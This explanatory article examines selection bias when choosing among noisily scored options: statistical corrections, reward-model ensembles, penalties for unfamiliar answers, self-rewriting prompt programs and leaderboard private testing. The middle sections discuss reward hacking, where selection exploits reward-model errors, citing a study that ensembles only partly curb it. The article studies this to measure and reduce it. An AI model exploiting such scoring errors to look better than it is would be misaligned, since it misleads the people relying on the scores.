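*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that other kinds of noise can break this rule. Each true value is +1 or −1 and each error is +10 or −10, with equal probability. A reading of 9 can only be −1 + 10, and a reading of −9 can only be 1 − 10, so the option that reads −9 is better.

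### When does correction help?

In practice, the chooser has to estimate m and s from the same scores. Berman and colleagues use the average of all the estimates for m. For s², they take the variance of the estimates and subtract the variance expected from noise, or use zero if the result is negative.

For two options whose noise has the same known standard deviation σ, this method lowers the top estimate by σ²/L, where L is its lead over the other. If the lead is less than 1.41σ, the method reports the midpoint of the two estimates. When the options are equally good and their noise is independent and normal, this cuts the bias from 0.56σ to 0.18σ. But if one option is better by 3σ, the reported value is about a third of σ too low, while the raw estimate is almost exactly right.

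Berman and colleagues compared such corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They measured the gap between treatments by Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' outcomes. The table shows which method they recommend for reducing bias.

| Cohen's d | To estimate the chosen treatment's value | To estimate the best treatment's value |
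|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap |
| 0.8 | Raw average | Raw average |

Cross-fitting runs the double estimator twice, swapping the halves the second time, and averages the two results. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the original participants, with replacement. It measures how far the winning average in these samples tends to rise above the original winning average, then subtracts that amount from the original.

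The recommendations fit the two-option formulas. At d = 0.8, the gap is between 2.5 and 5.7 times the noise in each treatment's average, so there is hardly any bias to correct. Correction also makes an estimate more variable. Berman and colleagues warn that a company comparing a new version of a product with its current one may find the corrected estimate too uncertain to justify a switch.

The highest raw average was still the best basis for choosing, because splitting the data makes wrong choices more likely. With a gap of one σ, choosing with half the data raises the error rate from 24% to 31%. The bootstrap avoids this increase because it uses all the data to choose and then corrects the reported value.

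In a second simulation, Berman and colleagues imitated tests on Optimizely, a platform for comparing versions of a website. They gave 82% of the versions no effect and compared 2 to 10 versions using 5,700 visitors. With few versions, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error. With more versions, shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive on bias, and the bootstrap had the lowest mean squared error. Picking the version with the highest raw average again gave the smallest selection loss, whatever the number of versions.

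### Unequal noise can change the winner

Suppose the inspector measures machine A with a worse gauge than machine B. A's reading is 13 with σ = 2, and B's is 12 with σ = 1. With m = 10 and s = 1 as before, A's reliability is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and its expected output is 10.6. B's reliability is 0.5 and its expected output is 11. An inspector who uses shrinkage therefore picks B, although A has the higher reading.

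This requires knowing how the true values vary. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues study a chooser who knows how noisy each estimate is but not the distribution of true values. An earlier proposal for this problem, made for choosing online ads, was to subtract a fixed multiple of each option's noise level from its estimate and pick the highest result.

Both this rule and taking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule. For example, suppose 1,000 options have true values that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The estimates are exact for 993 of them but extremely noisy for the other seven. At least one of those seven will have a large positive error 99% of the time, so the highest estimate nearly always belongs to one of them. That option is worth about 1 on average, while the best of the 993 is worth about 7.5.

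Subtracting a multiple of the noise would solve this case, but no multiple works in every case. If the multiple is small, very noisy options can still win. If it is large, it can also push down moderately noisy options, even if they include most of the good ones. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues combine both problems in one construction where every multiple fails. Their proof covers true values drawn from any distribution with a monotone hazard rate, so the rule can fail even when the tails are no heavier than an exponential distribution's.

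Their alternative ignores the noisiest options. The chooser picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the options, starting with the least noisy, and takes the highest estimate among them. The fraction is random because the chooser can't tell how much noise is too much without knowing how widely the true values vary. In the 1,000-option example, this rule averages nearly 6.5. The chooser needs to know only the order of the noise levels, not their sizes.

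The general guarantee is much weaker. If a share p of the options have small enough noise, the rule achieves at least p²/20 of the expected highest true value, which is only 1/80 when p = ½. This limits how badly the rule can do, but it doesn't show that the rule beats shrinkage when the chooser has a reasonable estimate of m and s. If nearly all the options are too noisy, even a chooser who knows the distribution can do little better than pick at random.

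### Valuing the winner with a second scorer

A developer can choose an answer with one reward model and estimate its value with another. This is the double estimator, and its estimate is unbiased only if the two models' errors are independent.

Let c be the correlation between the two models' errors on the same answer, and suppose both have noise σ. Their scores share the true value and part of the error, so the covariance between them is s² + cσ². An answer that the first model scores one point above average therefore scores (s² + cσ²)/(s² + σ²) points above average with the second. The first model's winner is κₙ√(s² + σ²) above average, so the second model reports an average gain of

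κₙ(s² + cσ²)/√(s² + σ²).

For 16 near-equal answers with s = 0.2 and σ = 1, this gives:

| Correlation between the errors, c | Gain reported by the second model | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.07 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the reported gain six times too large, because the true gain is small. The true gain is the same in every row because the second model is not used to choose the winner. Choosing by the average of both models would raise the true gain to 0.10 if their errors were independent, but the developer would then need a third scorer or shrinkage to estimate the winner's value.

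The errors must also average zero for the kinds of answer the first model tends to select. Bastani and colleagues constructed examples in which this condition fails even though the predictions look accurate and stable on past data. In these examples, the analysts use separate samples to choose and evaluate, but the reported gain is still arbitrarily far from the truth.

Regularization is one reason that models trained on separate samples can share an error. It keeps a model from fitting noise by pulling its predictions towards zero where data are scarce. Suppose a common treatment has a true effect of −0.5 and a rare one has a true effect of −1, but the model predicts almost 0 for the rare one because it has so little data. Analysts then choose the rare treatment. A second model trained on another sample of the same kind also predicts almost 0 for it, so the estimated gain over the common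 treatment is about 0.5, when the change actually loses 0.5.

This problem doesn't arise when an experiment compares the average results of a few treatments, because each average is unbiased. For decisions tailored to individuals, Bastani and colleagues call inverse probability weighting the gold standard when past decisions were random. This method uses the real outcomes of people whose past treatment matches the new policy, weighted to represent everyone else. When there are many possible treatments, few people match and the estimate becomes very noisy.

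### Averaging several scorers

Combining reward models can improve the choice because some of their errors cancel. Suppose m reward models each have noise σ, and every pair has error correlation c. The sum of their errors contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of cσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(c + (1 − c)/m).

| Number of models, m | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
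|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.75σ² | 0.95σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.92σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.55σ² | 0.91σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50σ² | 0.90σ² |

Models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 can't do better than two independent models, however many the developer trains. For the 16 near-equal answers, the correlated models would raise the true gain from 0.07 to at most 0.10.

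The developer can also use the minimum rule, which gives each answer the lowest score from any model, or a variance-penalized rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance among the scores from their mean. For two models, the minimum is the mean minus half the difference between the scores, so it also penalizes disagreement.

These penalties don't help if all the answers are equally hard to score and the errors are independent and normal. The amount by which two models disagree is then independent of their average error, so subtracting it only adds noise. For example, the minimum of two scores has a noise variance of 0.68σ², compared with 0.50σ² for their mean.

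Penalties are more useful when bad answers have noisier scores. In the earlier example of over-optimization, good answers score 2 or 0, while the 4% of answers that are poor score 3 or −1. Suppose two reward models make these errors independently. A poor answer with one high and one low score has a minimum of −1, which is lower than any good answer's minimum, but its mean of 1 can tie with or beat a good answer's mean. A selector that draws two answers picks a poor one 0.6% of the time if it ranks them by minimum score and 2.1% of the time if it ranks them by mean score.

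With 100 answers, each rule returns a poor answer 22% of the time, compared with 63% for a single model. The remaining failures are poor answers that both models score 3, which a penalty for disagreement can't catch because the models agree. With 500 answers, the failure rate rises to 71%, so adding a second model delays over-optimization but doesn't prevent it.

An early study of real reward models, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), reached a similar conclusion. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. But even separately pretrained members sometimes made the same mistakes.

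### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A newer method needs only one reward model. Yu and colleagues assume that a reward model is least accurate on answers unlike those it usually sees, and they penalize such answers in four steps:

1. Generate ordinary answers to a set of training questions. Nobody has to label them as right or wrong.
2. Run the answers through the reward model and record the signals inside one of its layers.
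3. Train a second, smaller network to predict those signals from the question and answer.
4. For each new answer, measure the second network's prediction error and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score.

The second network predicts well for familiar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding a program for reaching states it can't yet predict.

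Yu and colleagues trained the second network on GSM8K questions and tested the method with up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
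|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers by 9.6 percentage points. Stopping at the best number of answers would have recovered 7.8 of those points without the penalty, but would have required knowing where to stop. Accuracy with the penalty still fell slightly after its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising steadily.

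On the other two tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so most of the benefit came from offsetting its poor scores. A developer who doesn't know how good the reward model is can't easily tell how strong to make the penalty. On GSM8K, the penalty worked best with 60% to 80% of the total weight.

The choice of signals to predict also mattered. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's internal signals with those of a random network, accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%. The larger designs for the second network, which predicts the signals, had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but led to slightly worse choices, probably because they also predicted the signals for unusual answers well.

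One example suggests that some of the improvement came from ranking badly formatted answers lower. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A simple format check would also have caught that answer, because it lacked the required final line. The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not how wrong its score is, so it can also reject a correct answer that uses an unusual method.

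### Adjusting the caution to each question

The right amount of caution may differ between questions. Soft best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism both choose partly at random, but soft best-of-n favours high scores more strongly. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that moves between the two according to how the scores for a question are distributed.

They first rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. An answer that scores r gets the weight

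[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ sets the overall strength of selection. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight e^(r/λ) used in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, it is the linear weight 1 + r/λ, the cautious extreme. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential weight, 2.5 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.7 times as likely under the linear weight.

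To set α, the method looks at the K highest scores, where K is about the square root of the number of answers. For each one, it divides the next-highest score's distance from 1 (that of the answer ranked K + 1) by this score's own distance from 1. It then takes the logarithm of each ratio and averages the results. If h is this average, then

α = 1 + h/(h + h₀),

where h₀ is a constant that the developer sets.

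Suppose the top three scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 and the fourth is 0.60. The ratios are 8, 4 and 2, so h = 1.39. With h₀ = 0.1, α is 1.93, which is close to the cautious extreme. If the top three scores are instead 0.62, 0.61 and 0.605, h is only 0.03 and α is 1.23.

Hsu and colleagues call a large h a heavy tail, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum, not that a few have extreme errors. They argue that stronger selection can then add little to the score but may favour badly overrated answers. When high scores are rare, mild selection would seldom find one. Their mathematical argument compares upper limits on each method's loss, so it doesn't prove which will do better on a particular question.

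Best-of-Tails was tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. As the number of answers grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then got worse, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat all three in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with a Gemma reward model on competition mathematics. In others it only matched best-of-n or InferenceTimePessimism.

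Hsu and colleagues warn that h is unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers and can be misleading when scores cluster around several values. The method also uses only the scores, so it cannot distinguish a group of correct answers near the maximum from a group that shares the same error. If the answers are all correct, mild selection among them does no harm, because it treats them nearly as ties.

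### Treating near-ties as ties

A selector can also keep a default unless another option leads by enough to justify a change. Berman and colleagues describe companies that test new versions against a current version they have already refined, so most of the new ones add nothing. If ten new versions and the current one are equally good and equally noisy, at least one new version will score higher than the current one 10 times out of 11. A company that always adopted the leader would then change versions often for no benefit.

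Shrinkage gives the size of the lead to require. If all the versions come from the same normal distribution and have equal noise, a lead of L has an expected true value of RL. If switching costs k, it pays only when

L > k/R.

For a cost of 0.1, the required lead is 0.2 when R = 0.5 and 2.5 when R = 0.04. The required lead should be higher if the current version is better than most new ones.

If switching is free, the threshold is zero, and favoring a default only gives up possible gains. Suppose a company wants at most a 5% chance of switching to a new version that is no better than the current one. With two versions and independent normal noise, it must require the new version's estimate to lead by 2.33σ. It will then adopt a version that is truly better by one σ only 17% of the time.

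A tie rule can also correct the reported value. In one method that Berman and colleagues tested, the bootstrap counts two treatments as equal when their averages are within a set limit, which is 1.9 standard errors of the difference for 100 participants. This works well when the treatments are exactly equal, but it can make the estimate worse when they are only close.

The remaining option is to measure the leaders again. Suppose the inspector can take 32 readings of 16 machines. One plan is to read every machine twice. Another is to read each machine once, take four more readings of each of the top four, and choose the finalist with the highest average over all five. With normal true values and σ = 1 for a single reading, the expected gains over a random pick are:

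| Plan | s = 1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading each, 16 in total | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| Two readings each, 32 in total | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| One each, then four more for the top four, 32 in total | At least 1.53 | At least 0.12 |
| Perfect measurement | 1.77 | 0.35 |

The second plan does better with the same number of readings because it takes no extra readings of machines that are unlikely to win. Leaving out the first reading removes the luck that got the winner into the final four, but its average still includes the luck that helped it win there. To correct for that, the inspector can shrink the five-reading average, using σ²/5 as the noise variance, or take new readings of the winner alone.

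For language-model answers, the second measurement has to come from a different source, such as a stronger model, a person or, for code, a set of tests, because a fixed reward model will repeat its first score. The second measurement is easiest to justify when the finalists differ by about as much as the noise in their scores, because selection loss is largest then. If the finalists' true values all lie within 0.05 of each other, even a perfect judge can add no more than 0.05.

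## How much of a reported gain survives when the best prompt or self-edit is retested?

People who build systems on language models often choose a prompt by scoring many similar versions on a small set of test questions, then keeping the version with the highest score and reporting that score. Some programs repeat this process without supervision, rewriting their own instructions and keeping any rewrite that scores better. Retesting the winner on new questions shows how much of the reported gain was real.

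If a prompt's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4 percentage points when p = 80% and n = 100. If 16 prompts were all 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 87%, which is 1.77 standard deviations, or about 7 points, too high.

But the prompts all answer the same questions, and a hard question defeats most of them. Their errors are therefore positively correlated, and only the questions that two prompts answer differently can separate them. If two equally accurate prompts disagree on a share q of all questions, the difference between their scores has a variance of q/n, compared with 2p(1 − p)/n for independent errors. The correlation is therefore

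c = 1 − q/(2p(1 − p)).

If every pair of prompts disagrees on 8% of the questions, c is 0.75, and the best of the 16 scores 3.5 points too high instead of 7. At 2% disagreement, it scores 1.8 points too high.

### How many different prompts are there in a pool of 100?

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures the bias in pools of 105 to 111 prompts. The researchers recorded which questions two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered correctly with each prompt. The three tasks were classifying film reviews by sentiment, sentences as subjective or objective, and news stories by topic. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. With 100 prompts and 100 questions, the winning prompt's score on the subjectivity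 task was 8.8 points too high on average.

The researchers estimate that a whole pool of prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, which the researchers had not expected. Each counted as only 0.02 to 0.04 of an independent prompt, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for each hand-written prompt or paraphrase. These fractions tend to fall as a group of correlated prompts grows, so they can be compared fairly only between groups of similar size.

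Their correction lowers the winning score by an amount based on this effective number. For example, with σ = 4 points, the shortcut σ√(2 ln n) gives a reduction of 12 points for 105 prompts but only 6 for 3.5. In their tests, correcting for the effective number matched or beat every other method on mean squared error, including cross-fitting and the bootstrap. Correcting for the full number of prompts lowered the score so much that it was worse than making no correction.

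The preprint's explanation is less convincing than its measurements. Other things being equal, correlation makes the bias smaller, but the researchers say it helps explain why real pools have a larger bias than independent prompts would. The effective number is also hard to reconcile with a bias of 8.8 points. With 100 questions, the standard deviation of a score is at most 5 points, so the best of four independent prompts would score only about 5 points too high.

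### A model that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang studied repeated selection, in which each winner becomes the starting point for the next round. In their main experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters starts from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the program works as follows:

1. The model sees its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
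2. The program scores the new versions on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stays the same throughout the run.
3. If the best new version scores higher than the current instruction, it takes its place. Otherwise, the current instruction stays.

The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other questions that they had kept out of the selection. The three tasks were TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types by the answer they call for; Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

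In one group of runs, every rewrite was tested on held-out questions. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the original sentence. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

When most rewrites are harmful, many of those that beat the current instruction are harmful rewrites that scored well by chance. Suppose a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current instruction and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite will look better 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 2.6 points in those cases. If the program adopts it, the program records an improvement while its true accuracy falls by 5 points.

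Hu and Tang also ran a larger study with a plan fixed in advance. Each figure in the table is an average over eight runs. "Excess" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and "gain" is the improvement in held-out accuracy since the start. Both are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Excess: 16 questions | Excess: 64 | Excess: 256 | Gain: 16 questions | Gain: 64 | Gain: 256 |
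|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | +13.7 | +18.5 | +24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | +14.0 | +19.8 | +20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | +1.5 | −1.1 | +3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in every case except Banking77, where it was just short of significance. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set clearly improved the final instruction only on TREC.

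### How a lucky instruction stays in place

When the program reuses its selection set, an instruction accepted because of a lucky score keeps that score. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 75% but got 15 of the 16 selection questions right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 80% has to get all 16 right to replace it. If its answers are independent of the current instruction's, it has a 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, chance of doing so. If both instructions were tested on 16 new questions, the rewrite would score higher slightly more than half the time.

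Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is weaker for a close paraphrase of the current instruction, which tends to get the same questions right, so its score benefits from the same luck.

Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were too high by 5.2 points on average, while their noise model gives 9.7 points for fresh questions. Lock-in would produce this smaller error, because each gain is measured against a score that is already inflated. In the last ten generations of the runs where they tested every rewrite, only 1.7% of rewrites beat the current instruction on the selection set, although 16% beat it on the held-out questions. But most of those 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out test, so many may not have been real improvements.

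Drawing new selection questions in every generation prevents lock-in, but it didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. On TREC with 64 questions, the final held-out gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones. Over three runs, the program accepted 33 rewrites with new questions, 39% of them harmful, and 16 with reused questions, 25% of them harmful. When most rewrites are harmful, each new set of questions is another chance for a harmful one to score well by luck, whereas reusing questions keeps an inflated score to beat, which blocks some of them. With only three runs of each kind, this result is tentative.

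### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

If most rewrites are harmful, it seems sensible to require more than a bare lead. Suppose the true effects of rewrites have mean μ and standard deviation s, and each measured gain has independent noise with standard deviation σ. After shrinkage, a rewrite's expected true effect is positive only if its measured gain exceeds

−μσ²/s².

A σ of 7.9 points is plausible for 16 questions. With that σ, if s is 5 points and the average rewrite loses 5 points, the threshold is 12.5 points, so the rewrite would have to get at least three more of the 16 questions right than the current instruction.

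Hu and Tang tried a rule of this kind, taking μ and s from pilot runs. They also tried a standard significance test and a rule called select-then-confirm, which picks the best rewrite on half the questions and accepts it only if it beats the current instruction on the other half.

On single decisions judged with fresh questions, the pilot-based rule with 16 questions gained 0.77 points more per decision than keep-if-better. This was mainly because it accepted a rewrite only 8% of the time, compared with 44% for keep-if-better. But over whole runs with reused questions, none of the rules reliably beat keep-if-better. With 16 questions, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points below it on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. As a rule for accepting rewrites, the significance test was much too strict on TREC, where it accepted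 only three in 16 runs and missed 7.4 points of gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

The pilot-based rule may still have a small benefit. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 3.2 points, so it could easily have missed an improvement of 1 point.

### Newer models and prompt optimizers

A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already competent. They tested two published prompt optimizers with the same model. GEPA has a language model analyze its failures and propose new instructions, then returns the one that scores highest on a validation set. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. The table compares the gain on the selection or validation set with the gain on the 600 held-out questions.

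| Method and starting point | Task | 16 questions: reported gain | 16 questions: held-out gain | 256 questions: reported gain | 256 questions: held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting, competent start | TREC | +14.8 | −1.5 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Self-rewriting, competent start | Banking77 | +11.7 | +0.2 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | +38.8 | +19.2 | +15.9 | +18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | +18.8 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
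| GEPA, strong start | TREC | +25.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | +25.0 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | +11.2 | +5.8 | +12.1 | +11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | +5.0 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +0.1 |

With 16 questions, about half of GEPA's reported gain on TREC survived retesting when GEPA started from one sentence, but only 6% survived when it started from a strong instruction. Once the large improvements have been made, the remaining candidates are about equal or worse, so most of the reported gain is noise. These figures apply to the scores GEPA uses for selection; its developers measured their published gains on separate test sets.

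A larger validation set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but didn't improve its final instructions. For the GEPA runs that started from one sentence, the table shows results after 1,000 evaluations. By then, GEPA had analyzed its failures 38 to 45 times with 16 validation questions and three to five times with 256. Hu and Tang also compared longer runs after 2,250 evaluations, and the larger set still hadn't produced better instructions. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same proposals with either set, and the larger one doubled its held-out gain on TREC but required 16 times as much evaluation.

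The prompt-selection preprint reports a similar trade-off. With a fixed budget, testing a few prompts on many questions worked best when a task was already near its highest achievable accuracy, but testing more prompts was better when there was still room to improve.

### Retesting on fresh questions

Hu and Tang suggest correcting the reported gain by setting aside 64 questions and scoring only the original and current instructions on them. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a run with 16 selection questions uses to score its rewrites. They compared several estimates with the held-out gain in 151 such runs, with typical error measured as root-mean-square error.

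| Estimate of the gain | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Selection score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Retesting on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The true gain averaged 6.2 points, so one such test is often not enough to distinguish a real improvement from none. Hu and Tang estimate that a developer would need a few hundred questions to detect a gain of a few points.

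Shrinkage also removed most of the average bias without needing new questions, but only because its errors in different settings cancelled. It corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks.

Questions stop being a fresh test once someone uses them to choose an instruction. If a developer runs the program ten times and keeps the instruction that scores best on the 64 questions, those questions have become another selection set.

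In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a method for using one pool of questions to both choose and score prompts. It splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the candidate prompts and the other to calculate their weighted average score. They tested it on mathematics and law questions with 11 models, two methods of generating prompts and four budgets. The highest score on the full pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and prompt-generation method. Using that score, they correctly judged whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 using SIREN.

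Those figures overstate the winner's curse. With the researchers' settings, a prompt that scores 40% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so the reference value is close to the average of all the candidates, and the best prompt may really be better than that average. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler method that repeatedly picks the highest scorer on one part of the pool and scores it on the rest. The highest score on the full pool was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above this method's estimate.

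The choice of reference can also change whether tuning appears to help. The default prompt for the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics and the reference value after tuning was 19.3%, so the researchers counted tuning as a failure. But the simpler method's estimate was 21.1%, which suggests that a developer who used only the top prompt would have scored higher than with the default.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

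Companies can select among whole models in the same way. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

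In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the highest rating by about 50 points, although when summarizing the same simulation they give a gain of about 100 points from just ten. They also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard, where the copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulation draws ratings from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determines the result. In LMArena's own simulation, the advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixes real differences between versions with luck in the votes. One purpose of a benchmark is to find versions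 that are truly better, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck is bias.

A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. On the usual rating scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning, so near an even match one percentage point of win rate equals about 7 rating points. After 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of a win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or 6.3 rating points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 2.25 standard deviations too high, which is about 14 points.

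The bias is larger with fewer votes. The two identical copies had error margins of about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical versions would be rated about 21 points too high. LMArena points out that the copies' intervals overlap, so chance can explain the 17-point difference. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from chance.

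The operators also say that the bias soon disappears because released models keep receiving new votes. If the old votes stay in the rating, however, an equal number of new votes only halves the bias, whereas discarding the old votes removes it at once. LMArena planned to label a rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the model's developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

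The competition may still be unfair after new votes are collected, because a company that tests many versions can find one that is truly better and outrank a competitor that has a stronger range of models but submits only one. LMArena replied that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any company test as many versions as capacity allows. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, found no private versions from academic laboratories. They recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

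Even without private testing, the model at the top of a leaderboard may not be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports simulations based on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks models by accuracy. When the researchers redrew the test questions, the top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. They recommend reporting a group of plausible winners instead of just one.
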